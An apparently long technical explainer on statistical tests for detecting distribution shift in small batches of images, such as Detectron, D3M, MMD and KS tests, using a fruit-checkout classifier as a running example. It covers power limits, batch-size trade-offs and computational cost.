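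### Learning before the batch arrives

An operator can learn the kernel from other data beforehand to avoid using up a small batch on training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Two-Sample Testing*, train kernels on related tasks, each a pair of distributions with plenty of images. For the checkout, one task could compare stored photographs with tinted copies, and another two groups of fruit.

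Meta-MKL, the most powerful method in "Meta Two-Sample Testing", trains a separate deep kernel for each related task. When the real batch arrives, the method uses a small part of it only to choose the weights for averaging these kernels. This takes far fewer images than training a network because there is only one weight per task.

They tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, with related tasks built only from CIFAR-10's training images. The table shows rejection rates with 100 images from each set for training.

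| Test | 200 test images per set | 500 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-MKL | 28% | 73% | 97% |
| One deep kernel trained on all the related tasks | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| Deep kernel trained on the 100 images | 10% | 22% | 42% |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth trained on the 100 images | 9% | 14% | 28% |
| Classifier, comparing accuracy with chance | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The classifier test did no better with more test images, because the classifier had learned nothing useful from 100 training images per set. Doubling the number of training images hardly changed Meta-MKL's results, because it had done most of its learning in advance.

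Even choosing the weights may be unnecessary. On synthetic data, Meta-MKL had 79% power when it used 10 samples to choose the weights and 200 to test, and 78% when it used equal weights and tested on all 210. If this also holds for photographs, an operator could fix the kernel before deployment and test on the whole batch.

Having more images explains only part of the gain. When the ordinary deep kernel was also trained on the additional CIFAR-10 images, without their class labels, its rejection rate with 900 test images rose from 42% to about 75%, still well below 97%. The choice of related tasks therefore matters. Liu, Lu and colleagues warn that their method favours differences like those it was trained on. The false-alarm guarantee holds regardless, but the monitor may have little power against a camera fault that nobody simulated.

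Guille-Escuret, Rodríguez and colleagues, in *Contrastive Self-supervision Defines General-Purpose Similarity Functions*, use a network that needs no related tasks and no training on the batch. Contrastive learning trains it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar features to different photographs. The kernel is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and the rest is an ordinary MMD permutation test. They trained the network on ImageNet without labels and compared it with one trained to classify. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the rejection rates were as follows:

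| Features | 50 images per set | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 15% | 33% | 70% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Ordinary classifier | 10% | 14% | 31% | 88% | 100% |

With 200 test images, the contrastive features detected the shift 70% of the time and Meta-MKL only 28%. The comparison is uneven because, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge, the earlier methods they cite had no outside data like ImageNet to learn from. This hardly matters for a shop, since anyone can use a network already trained on a large photograph collection.

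A proposed variant of the test sets the threshold by shuffling only reference images. It needs twice as many reference images, and because the batch is not shuffled with them, it lacks the exact guarantee of a permutation test. On the CIFAR datasets, its power was equal to or slightly lower than that of the original test.

*AutoSciDACT* (2025) combines a contrastive embedding with a learned test. It compares sets of unequal size, as a monitor would, using 8,500 CIFAR-10 images and 1,500 from CIFAR-10.1. With the least sensitive kernel width, the result was 2.2 standard deviations above what unchanged data would give, and with the other widths it was more than ten.

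Contrastive features may change little when a new camera blurs or tints every picture, so a test that uses them could miss the change. Guille-Escuret and colleagues trained their network to treat altered copies of each photograph as alike, including blurred, mirrored, recoloured and grey versions. Training enforces this similarity in the final layers, and the test takes its features from earlier layers, so they probably keep some information about blur and colour. An operator can check by blurring and tinting photographs from the shop and running the test on them.

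## How many images a decision needs

Most of the learned tests needed hundreds of images to tell CIFAR-10 from its near copy, CIFAR-10.1, but a shop would prefer an answer from 10 or 50. Whether so few are enough depends largely on how many of them the change affects. A new camera affects every image, while a new fruit, such as quince, affects only some.

### When only some of the images are new

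Suppose a fraction ε of the incoming images is OOD and the rest are normal. The batch distribution is then a mixture, Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, where R is the distribution of the OOD images. For any score, such as the classifier's top confidence, the cumulative distributions differ by

F_Q(v) − F_P(v) = ε · (F_R(v) − F_P(v))

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the KS gap is at most ε. The gap equals ε only if the score perfectly separates OOD images from normal ones.

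If a tenth of the fruit is quinces, the true gap is therefore at most 0.10. With 50 images, a very large reference set and a 5% significance level, a KS test on one score needs a gap of about 0.19 to raise the alarm, nearly twice as much. Setting the required gap equal to ε gives the batch size at which the two meet:

n = ln(2K/α) / (2ε²)

As before, K is the number of scores tested and α is the significance level.

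| Share of OOD images | 1 score | 20 scores | 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| 10% | 184 | 334 | 530 |
| 5% | 740 | 1,340 | 2,120 |
| 1% | 18,400 | 33,400 | 53,000 |

At these batch sizes, even a perfect score gives only about a 50% chance of an alarm. With one score and 10% quinces, the test needs about 260 images to reach 80% power. Halving the share of quinces quadruples the number of images needed.

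MMD has the same problem. The MMD between P and the mixture is ε times the MMD between P and R, so when a tenth of the images are OOD, MMD² is a hundredth of its value when all of them are.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because a small batch may contain no OOD images at all. It is then an ordinary batch, and a test can raise the alarm on it only as often as it raises false alarms. For any test,

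power ≤ 1 − (1 − α) · (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose 10% of incoming images show quinces, a fruit the classifier wasn't trained on. In random batches of 10 images, 35% will contain no quince, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate has a power of at most 67%. If only 1% of images show quinces, its power is at most 14%.

The KS test falls far short of this limit because it tests for a gap anywhere in the distribution, while a few odd images affect only one end. Counting suspicious images works better. Suppose a threshold on some score flags 1% of normal fruit and 90% of quinces. A normal batch of 50 has a 1.4% chance of three or more flags, so the monitor can raise an alarm at three. If 10% of the images are quinces, it raises the alarm 88% of the time. A weaker score, which flags 5% of normal fruit and half of the quinces, needs about 180 images for 80% power.

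If only 1% of the fruit is quinces, the better score needs about 1,000 images. At a checkout that weighs 500 pieces of fruit a day, that takes two days, during which the classifier mislabels about ten quinces. The KS test would need more than a month. But a score this good could flag nine out of ten quinces as they arrive, with about five false flags a day. For rare OOD images, judging each image separately makes more sense than waiting for a batch.

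### Training classifiers to disagree

Small batches are more promising when every image has changed. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a test evaluated on batches of 10 to 50 images. Detectron uses disagreement between classifiers to detect shifts that may make the deployed classifier less accurate.

Many different classifiers could label the twenty fruits in the training data equally well. Nearly all of them would give an ordinary lemon the same label, because the training data contains many lemons. But one might label a quince as a lemon and another might label it as a pear, because nothing in the training data determines the answer. Detectron searches for such alternative classifiers and flags the batch if it finds them more easily for the batch than for normal images.

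The procedure has five steps:

1. Copy the deployed classifier.
2. Train the copy further on the original training images, with their correct labels, and on the batch, where it should give different labels from the deployed classifier.
3. Stop after at most ten passes through the data, or sooner if accuracy on separate normal images drops by more than 5%.
4. Set aside the batch images on which the copy now disagrees with the deployed classifier, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Use at most five copies.
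5. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagrees.

The second step needs a loss that rewards disagreement. If the deployed classifier assigns an image to class y, and the copy gives class c the probability p_c, the loss for that image is

loss = −1/(N − 1) · Σ_{c≠y} log p_c

where N is the number of classes. Suppose there are three fruits and the deployed classifier says "lemon". A copy that gives lemon 90% and the other two fruits 5% each has a loss of 3.0. If it gives lemon nothing and the others 50% each, the loss falls to 0.69, the lowest possible value. Simply maximising the ordinary training loss for "lemon" would be unstable, because that loss has no upper limit.

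Agreement on the training images takes priority over disagreement on the batch. Each of the n images in the batch gets a weight of 1/(n + 1). If a correct label on a training image earns one point, changing every label in a batch of ten earns only 10/11 of a point. Training should therefore not make a copy lose even one correct training label in order to disagree on the whole batch.

### Calibration without splitting the batch

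A flexible network can eventually learn to disagree on any small set of images, including normal ones. Ginsberg and colleagues prove a result for held-out images but did not split the batch, because that would leave too few images for the test.

Instead, they run the whole procedure on normal images that the classifier has not seen. For a batch of 50, they draw 50 normal images, train the copies to disagree on them and record the disagreement rate. They repeat this 100 times with different images and use the 95th percentile as the threshold. The copies overfit in these runs too, so the threshold accounts for overfitting. An operator can do this before release, because calibration needs no images from the batch being tested.

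Calibration matters because the copies often disagree on normal images. Ginsberg's thesis, *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (2023), includes a figure in which the copies disagreed on roughly 12 to 26 of 50 normal CIFAR-10 images. The range was roughly 20 to 35 for images from CIFAR-10.1.

Too much training makes the test useless, because the disagreement rate approaches 100% on both kinds of images. As a general guideline, Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the copies disagree on about half of the normal images.

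A threshold based on 100 calibration runs is also imprecise, with a true false-alarm rate that could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. More runs would narrow this range. But with ten images, the disagreement rate can take only eleven values, so the threshold would still be coarse.

A second version of Detectron uses more of the information in the copies' outputs. It averages the class probabilities of the deployed classifier and all the copies, then computes the entropy of this average for each image:

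entropy = −Σ_c p̄_c · log p̄_c

The entropy is low when the classifiers agree confidently and high when they spread their probability over many classes. A KS test compares the entropies for the batch with those from the calibration runs, and further calibration sets the threshold for its p-value.

### Results with 10, 20 and 50 images

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on two image datasets. The first was CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of CIFAR-10. The deployed classifier was a ResNet18, a fairly small standard network, and its accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-10.1. The second dataset, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, which the classifier labels as cancerous or benign. The classifier was trained on images from three hospitals, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 81% on images from another hospital.

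The table shows how often each test detected the shift at the 5% significance level. Each figure comes from 100 random batches, so its standard error can reach five percentage points. Every image in these batches came from the shifted dataset.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1: 10 images | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17: 10 images | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
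| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 54% | 83% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 52% | 68% | 14% | 26% | 82% |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 40% | 74% | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| KS tests on softmax outputs | 7% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| KS test on a distance in the embedding | 5% | 3% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 89% |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 24% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 62% | 69% |
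| Classifier two-sample test | 3% | 4% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| H-divergence | 2% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 23% |

With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, the entropy version of Detectron detected the shift 92% of the time, while KS tests on softmax outputs detected it only 12% of the time. With ten images, Detectron missed the shift about two-thirds of the time.

The ordinary ensemble is five classifiers trained in the usual way from different random starting points. With ten images from CIFAR-10.1, it did about as well as Detectron, which trains classifiers to disagree. With 50 images, Detectron did substantially better.

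On Camelyon17, ten images were enough for Detectron to detect the shift, although the loss of accuracy was similar to that on CIFAR-10.1. The loss of accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many images are needed to detect a shift. The Camelyon17 images from the new hospital have visibly higher contrast because of different equipment and methods, whereas CIFAR-10.1 looks very similar to CIFAR-10. A new checkout camera that changed the contrast of every picture would probably be closer to Camelyon17.

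Ginsberg and colleagues also compared Detectron with Projection Norm, a method for predicting a classifier's error on unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10.1, Projection Norm detected the shift 11% of the time with 10 images, 39% with 50, 76% with 200 and 99% with 500.

### Why deep-kernel MMD got worse with more images

On CIFAR-10.1, deep-kernel MMD detected the shift 24% of the time with 10 images but only 5% with 50. This drop is too large to be due to chance, and it is odd because more images should make a test more powerful.

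The 5% equals the test's false-alarm rate, which is how often a valid test raises the alarm if its kernel has learned nothing useful. A deep kernel has to learn from part of the batch, and 50 images are too few for it to learn a subtle difference. Ginsberg and colleagues note that earlier work had validated the method only with 200 or more images, and they describe severe overfitting as a common problem of such tests on small samples. Even with 100 training images per set, the deep kernel that Liu, Lu and colleagues trained had low power with 200 test images.

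The 24% is therefore the result that needs explaining, because a kernel trained on even fewer images should not have learned more. The most likely explanation is that the test raised too many false alarms with ten images, perhaps because a threshold from such a small sample was unreliable. Running the same code on batches of ten normal CIFAR-10 images would show whether this is right. If the test raised the alarm on a quarter of those batches too, the 24% would be a false-alarm rate rather than power, and the 42% on Camelyon17 with ten images would also be doubtful.

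### How far the Detectron results carry over

The 100 batches show how much the results vary with the choice of images, but not with the deployed classifier. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, ran Detectron with much smaller networks, which were only about 61% accurate on CIFAR-10. With the standard weighting, the disagreement version detected none of the CIFAR-10.1 shifts with 10, 20 or 50 images. The entropy version detected 60%, 40% and 50% of them, respectively, but none of the Camelyon17 shifts.

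These results come from few runs, with standard errors of up to 17 percentage points, but they differ too much from the original results for chance alone to explain the gap. One possible reason is that a weak classifier allows a lot of disagreement on normal images, so the disagreement rate can rise less on shifted ones. Saragih and colleagues also propose their own version, which trains a generator of classifiers instead of individual copies. It did better overall but was erratic. Using the entropy statistic, it detected every Camelyon17 shift with 10 images, none with 20 and 24% with 50.

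*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) lists three factors that strongly affect Detectron: the deployed classifier's performance, the type of model, and the size and nature of the incoming data. Ginsberg illustrates the effect of model type with points on a plane, in two classes separated by a curved boundary. Straight-line classifiers are too simple to disagree on new points, so Detectron has nothing to detect. Very flexible classifiers can disagree even on points close to the training data.

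It may also be possible to improve the loss function. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a replacement, but it is equivalent to the original when there are only two classes, as in Camelyon17, so it would make no difference there. The paper's small-batch comparison uses heart-disease records with five classes, so it does not show how much the new loss would help with images.

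A newer method, D3M, does not train on the batch. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) give the classifier a last layer that produces a range of plausible logits for each image instead of a single set. D3M uses this range to draw many alternative sets of labels for the batch. It counts how many labels in each set differ from the classifier's usual predictions and keeps the highest count. It raises an alarm if this count is unusually high compared with the highest counts from normal batches.

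| Images in the batch | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M on CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| D3M on Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% |

These figures look close to Detectron's, but Nguyen and colleagues used a 10% significance level, while the figures they give for Detectron match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. The comparison therefore favours D3M. D3M's results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for ten images from Camelyon17. Its practical advantage is that it needs neither training nor the original training data once the classifier is in use.

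### Claims for batches of four or five

Two other methods reportedly achieve almost perfect detection with even fewer images. *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the deployed network's internal activity. A convolutional network has many channels, each of which responds to a certain pattern anywhere in the image. For each channel, the method averages the response over all positions and images in the batch, then subtracts the average over the training data. The batch's score is the average size of these differences across channels.

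Many networks already store the training averages in their batch-normalisation layers, which use them to rescale the responses, so the method needs no reference images or extra training. Averaging over positions also helps with small batches because each image contributes many values per channel, although neighbouring values are far from independent.

With batches of four, the score separated CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, from SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits, with an AUROC of 0.999. This was a proof of concept on one very easy pair. In single-image experiments with a trained detector, Dong and colleagues found that the network's first five layers, which mostly respond to simple visual features, were enough to separate the two datasets. Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of other everyday things, required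 deeper layers.

Their other results are for single images and use an additional small classifier, which they often trained on examples of the OOD data. The results therefore do not show that four images are enough for a subtle or unknown shift. To use the score, an operator would also have to compute it for many normal batches of four and set a threshold from those values, as in Detectron's calibration.

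The second method uses a flow-based model, a network that converts each image into a list of numbers by a reversible calculation. Training makes the numbers for normal images follow a standard normal distribution as closely as possible. The model also gives each image a likelihood, but this can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives photos of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

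A typicality test tries to avoid this problem by flagging batches whose average likelihood is unusually low or high. It fails if the OOD images have normal likelihoods. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models*, show that such images are easy to produce. Doubling the contrast of the house numbers was enough to give them about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10 images.

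Their own method ignores the likelihood and checks whether the numbers still follow a standard normal distribution. It takes the last part of the model's output, which consists of 48 channels with 16 numbers each, and treats every channel as a separate data point. A batch of five images thus provides 240 data points. From these it estimates a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and computes

score = ½ · (−log|Σ| + tr(Σ) + μᵀμ − 16)

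where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ and tr(Σ) is the sum of its diagonal entries. This is the KL divergence between the fitted normal distribution and the standard one. It is zero if the mean is zero and the numbers are uncorrelated with variance 1. If the variance of every number rises to 4, the score is 12.9. It also rises if the numbers become correlated, which Zhang and colleagues observed for neighbouring positions in OOD images.

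With batches of five, the method had an average AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.646 for the typicality test. At the threshold where misses and false alarms were equally common, both rates averaged 4.6%.

Most of the dataset pairs combined very different images, such as clothing and handwritten digits, or house numbers and ordinary photographs. Some of the OOD sets were uniform noise or images of a single colour. Zhang and colleagues also included images whose contrast they had adjusted so that their likelihoods matched those of normal images. Including these images lowered the typicality test's average.

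When distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the method reached an AUROC of only about 0.70 even with 200 images, while the typicality test reached 0.72. Distinguishing quinces from other fruit is more like this task than like distinguishing house numbers from animals. The results for batches of four and five are therefore relevant to gross faults, such as a camera that sends noise or points at the wrong scene, but have little bearing on new classes that resemble the known ones.

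### Choosing a batch size

A larger batch makes each decision more reliable but delays it. Almansour and Tonguz's latency figures exclude the time needed to collect a batch, which could be most of the delay at a quiet checkout.

If the monitor tests separate batches of n images and detects the shift in each with probability β (the test's power), the average delay before the first alarm is n/β images. The table shows this delay for the detection rates of Ginsberg and colleagues, assuming that the shift starts at the beginning of a batch.

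| | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images until the alarm: Detectron (entropy), CIFAR-10.1 | 29 | 36 | 54 |
| Images until the alarm: softmax outputs, Camelyon17 | 63 | 53 | 57 |
| False alarms per 1,000 normal images | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

With Detectron, batches of ten give the fastest alarm on average, even though each batch has only a 35% chance of raising one. But they produce five times as many false alarms as batches of 50. To bring false alarms down to the same number, the operator would have to lower the significance level for batches of ten from 5% to 1%, which would reduce their power. A hundred calibration runs are also too few to set a 1% threshold reliably, because the threshold would depend on the one or two most extreme runs.

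Nguyen and colleagues leave the batch size to the user for similar reasons. Small batches can reveal a critical change early, but their noisier estimates may raise more alarms than the user will tolerate.

An operator can start by deciding which change the monitor must detect and what share of the images it would affect. The upper limit on power then gives a minimum batch size. If the change affects 5% of images, for example, no test at the 5% significance level can reach 80% power with fewer than 31 images. To find how many images a particular test needs, the operator can mix altered or unfamiliar photographs into stored normal ones in the expected proportion and try the test on batches of several sizes.

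The simulation should use independent images. If the checkout takes four pictures of each piece of fruit, a required sample size of 184 means 184 pieces of fruit, or 736 pictures.

One monitor can also use two batch sizes. Suppose it runs a KS test on the top confidence after every 50 images at a 1% significance level, and another after every 1,000 images at 4%. With a very large reference set, the first test raises an alarm at a gap of 0.23 and the second at 0.044. A badly blurred lens could trigger the first test within 50 images, while a slight loss of confidence would go undetected until the second. Together, the tests would produce at most about one false alarm per 4,000 normal images.

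## What each decision costs in computation

Once a batch is complete, most of the computation needed to reach a decision is repetition. A permutation test recomputes its statistic hundreds of times. A learned test passes over its training images many times, and usually has to train from scratch for the next batch. The amount of computation per decision depends largely on how much the operator can do once, before deployment.

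### How many shuffles a p-value needs

With B shuffles, the formula p = (1 + count)/(1 + B) cannot give a value below 1/(B + 1). For 100 shuffles, that minimum is 0.0099, which is low enough for a significance level of 5% or 1%. A Bonferroni correction over many permutation tests requires far more shuffles. With 1,000 coordinates, the threshold is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, so each coordinate needs at least 19,999 shuffles. With fewer, the monitor could never raise the alarm, whatever the batch contained. MMD avoids this problem because it is a single test on all the numbers together, and the KS test avoids it because its p-value comes from a formula.

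*Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (Chaibub Neto, 2024) gives 100 to 1,000 shuffles as the usual range. By default, Seldon's `alibi_detect.cd.keops.mmd` module runs 100 shuffles at a 5% significance level, and Renate, a Python library for retraining neural networks, runs 1,000.

A hundred shuffles keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the result depends partly on which shuffles are drawn. Suppose a batch would have a p-value of 0.03 with every possible shuffle. With 100 random shuffles, the test misses this batch 18% of the time, so running it twice can give different answers. With 1,000 shuffles, the test almost always flags it.

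The test can often stop early. At the 5% level with 999 shuffles, it raises the alarm only if at most 49 shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, so it can stop once 50 have done so. Normal batches take about 200 shuffles on average. With the threshold of 0.00005 and 19,999 shuffles, one such shuffle rules out an alarm, so each coordinate of a normal batch takes about ten shuffles on average. Only a coordinate that raises the alarm needs all 19,999.

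### What recurs with every batch

A shuffle only rearranges numbers that the monitor has already computed. A training step takes much more computation because it runs images through a network and then adjusts the network's weights. Calibration rounds can also take a lot of computation, but the operator can finish them before release.

| Test | Once, before deployment | For every batch |
|---|---|---|
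| KS tests | Sort the reference values | Look up the batch values |
| MMD with a fixed kernel | Compare the reference images with each other | Compare the batch with the reference set, then shuffle |
| MMD on features from a pretrained network | Train the network, compute the reference features | Compute the batch features, then proceed as above |
| Classifier two-sample test | Nothing | Train a classifier |
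| Deep-kernel MMD | Nothing | Train a network, then shuffle |
| Detectron | 100 calibration rounds | Train up to five copies of the classifier |

Each of Detectron's calibration rounds also trains up to five copies, so calibration can require training 500 copies. The operator has to repeat calibration after replacing the classifier or changing the batch size. The H-divergence test fits its models again after every shuffle, so 100 shuffles add 100 rounds of fitting for each batch.

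The monitor can reuse the embedding and softmax outputs that the fruit classifier already computes for every picture. By default, Seldon's module computes the reference images' features once, when the detector starts.

### Comparing the batch with the reference set

Let m be the number of reference images, k the number of images in the batch and d the number of values per image. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, give the computing time of the two standard tests as

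MMD: O(d(m² + k² + mk))

KS: O(d(m log m + k log k))

The O means that the time grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. MMD compares every pair of images, and each comparison reads d values. The KS tests sort the values of each coordinate, and sorting m values takes about m log m steps.

With m = 10,000 reference images and a batch of k = 50, there are about 50 million pairs within the reference set, 500,000 between the reference set and the batch, and 1,225 within the batch. The operator can compute the pairs within the reference set in advance because they don't involve the batch. Bar-Shalom and colleagues note in the final version of their paper that this reduces the time per decision to O(d(k² + mk)).

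The permutation test complicates the computation because each shuffle puts reference images into the "batch". A common solution is to store the similarities of all pairs in a table and look them up after each shuffle. According to *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), permutation tests had seemed slow partly because a widely used program copied the whole table for every shuffle. Reading the stored table in shuffled order avoids the copying.

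At four bytes per entry, the table takes 400 megabytes of memory for 10,000 reference images and 4 terabytes for a million. Chaibub Neto stores the similarities between the reference set and the batch once instead of twice, which saves some memory and gives the same p-values. This removes a quarter of the entries when the two sets are the same size, but only 0.5% for 10,000 reference images and a batch of 50.

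A monitor with a small batch can do without the table. Before deployment, the operator adds up each reference image's similarities to all the others and stores the totals. When a batch arrives, the monitor computes its similarities to the reference set and updates the totals. Each shuffle then picks k images to play the batch. Let T be the sum of all the totals, R the sum of the totals for the k chosen images, and A the sum of the similarities among those k images, counting each pair twice. The other two sums in the MMD formula follow by subtraction:

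between the two groups: R − A

within the remaining images: T − 2R + A

For a batch of 50, each shuffle therefore takes 1,225 comparisons instead of about 50 million look-ups. A thousand shuffles take 1.2 million comparisons, in addition to the 500,000 between the batch and the reference set. The operator has to choose the bandwidth beforehand because changing it would change every total.

KS tests also run faster if the reference values are sorted in advance. The monitor then only has to find where each batch value would fit, which takes about twenty steps in a list of a million. For ten images with 1,000 softmax outputs each, that makes about 200,000 steps, whereas sorting the reference set again would mean sorting a billion values, a million for each output.

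A smaller reference set also saves time. Bar-Shalom and colleagues warn that using a subset makes the tests less powerful, but the loss is small if the subset is much larger than the batch. The KS test depends on the two sample sizes through mk/(m + k), which is 50 for a batch of 50 and an unlimited reference set, and 47.6 for a reference set of 1,000. Cutting a million reference images to 1,000 reduces power about as much as removing two or three images from the batch. It also increases the random variation of MMD by 5% when the image distribution hasn't shifted. However, every batch is compared with the same 1,000 images, so an unrepresentative selection affects every decision.

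### Shuffling groups of images

If the batch is large as well, the operator can shuffle groups of images instead of single ones. In *Cheap Permutation Testing*, Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025) divide the pooled images into s equal bins, add up the similarities within and between bins, and then shuffle only the bins. B shuffles take about Bs² steps instead of B(m + k)². With 1,000 images in each set, 20 bins and 1,000 shuffles, that is 400,000 steps instead of four billion.

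The false-alarm guarantee remains exact. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also prove that power stays close to that of the ordinary test, even if the number of bins doesn't grow with the number of images. But small batches allow few arrangements. If a batch of ten forms one bin and the reference set forms a hundred more, there are only 101 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.0099, however many times the test shuffles the bins.

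Bins can also keep the checkout camera's four pictures of each banana together, as long as all four go into the same bin.

### Fast approximations of MMD

Other methods save time by changing the statistic. The linear-time MMD splits the images into groups of four, two from the reference set and two from the batch, then computes the similarities within each group and averages the results. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of images instead of its square.

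The loss of power is severe when the shift is weak. For n images in each set and a computing time proportional to nᵗ, Ramdas and colleagues summarise the power for a shift in the mean as

power ≈ Φ( n^(t/2) · ‖Δ‖² / (σ²√(8d)) − z )

The full MMD has t = 2 and the linear-time version has t = 1. In the earlier example with 3,072 values per image and a shift of one standard deviation, the full test reached 80% power with about 400 images per set. With 400 images per set, the linear-time test has about 6% power. To reach 80%, it needs about 150,000 images per set, roughly the square of 400. It then makes about as many comparisons as the full test did with 400, so it saves no computation.

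An intermediate version divides the images into blocks, computes the full MMD within each block and averages the results. Using four blocks cuts the computation to a quarter, but the test then needs twice as many images for the same power, which cancels the saving. These versions make sense when images are plentiful and computing time is limited, but a monitor that has to wait for images usually has few of them and enough computing time.

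The test in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* keeps most of the power. It splits the sample and rescales the statistic so that it approximately follows a normal distribution if nothing has changed, which gives the threshold without shuffling. The paper reports that the test is hundreds of times faster than a permutation test but loses about a factor of √2 in power, which in the formula above would mean about 1.4 times as many images. Much of the speed advantage disappears if the permutation test stores its similarities. Chaibub Neto found that his version of the permutation test took only slightly longer than the permutation-free test and had considerably more power. The normal approximation is also doubtful for a batch of ten images.

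Other approximations use a smaller summary of the data. *Compress Then Test* (2023) describes turning each image into r random features, so that MMD becomes a distance between two averages and takes time proportional to (m + k)r. The operator can store the reference average as r numbers. But with a fixed set of features, the test cannot detect a shift that leaves all their averages unchanged. The paper's own method first compresses each sample into a smaller, representative set. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* notes that tests of this kind can run in less than quadratic time and still match the best possible rate for detecting small differences.

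*Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (2022) presents a method for continuous streams without fixed batches. The method keeps summaries of past observations and a small sample of each stretch of the stream. Its memory use grows as log t, and its processing time for each new observation grows as log² t, where t is the number of observations so far.

### Coverage-based detection

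Coverage-based detection, a method from Bar-Shalom and colleagues, does not use the reference set during operation. It uses one number per image, the classifier's confidence, which they define as 1 minus the entropy of the softmax outputs. The *coverage* of a threshold is the share of images whose confidence is at or above it.

Before deployment, the method uses ten target coverages between 10% and just over 90%. For each target, it sorts the reference images by confidence and searches for a suitable threshold. The share of reference images that pass a threshold only estimates the true coverage, so the method computes a lower bound from the binomial distribution. With m reference images, the search tries log₂ m thresholds, or 16 for 49,000 images, and all their bounds hold at once with a probability of at least 99%. The detector stores only the ten final thresholds and their bounds.

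When a batch arrives, the detector counts how many images pass each threshold. If b_j is the bound for threshold j and c_j is the share of the batch that passes, the statistic is the average shortfall:

V = (1/10) · Σⱼ max(0, b_j − c_j)

Suppose we use three thresholds, with lower bounds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on the fraction of images that pass, and the new camera has made the fruit classifier less confident. In a batch of ten, seven images pass the first threshold, three pass the second and three pass the third. The shortfalls are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, so their average, V, is 0.1. A t-test is then used to test whether V is significantly above zero. The computation time depends only on the batch size, not on the size of the reference set.

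With a simulated reference set of a million images and a batch of ten, one decision took 0.00047 seconds, compared with 95.3 seconds for KS tests on softmax outputs. These figures are 0.00052 and 97.1 seconds in the paper's final version. The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the KS tests processed the whole reference set again for every decision. If the reference values had been sorted in advance, the tests would have needed only the 200,000 steps calculated earlier.

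Speed matters more for a large company than for one shop. A checkout that weighs 500 pieces of fruit a day produces 50 batches of ten, which the slow KS tests would take about 80 minutes to process. A chain with a thousand checkouts would need 55 computers running all day for these tests, whereas coverage-based detection would take 23 seconds on one computer.

Coverage-based detection also ranked shifted batches above normal ones more reliably. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs altered by noise, rotation, zoom and adversarial changes, and on two sets of unusual natural images. The table shows the AUROC for ResNet50.

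| Method | 10 images | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based detection | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| KS tests on softmax outputs | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MMD on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| t-test on average entropy | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With ten images, MMD came close to coverage-based detection, although it had only 1,000 reference images and the KS tests had 49,000. On ImageNet-O, a collection of natural OOD photographs, MMD reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.61 for coverage-based detection. Results for single shifts come from 15 random splits and are noisy, but this difference is large. With 50 images, both methods were almost perfect. On another network, the small vision transformer ViT-T, coverage-based detection reached 0.89 with ten images, and no other method exceeded 0.69.

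The method reacts only to falling confidence. If more images than usual pass a threshold, the shortfall is zero, so a shift that makes the classifier more confident goes undetected. Sun and Lampert found such shifts with images of bobcats and of random black and white pixels. An appendix to the final version adds upper bounds that would detect rising confidence, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test them because they had not observed such a shift in their experiments.

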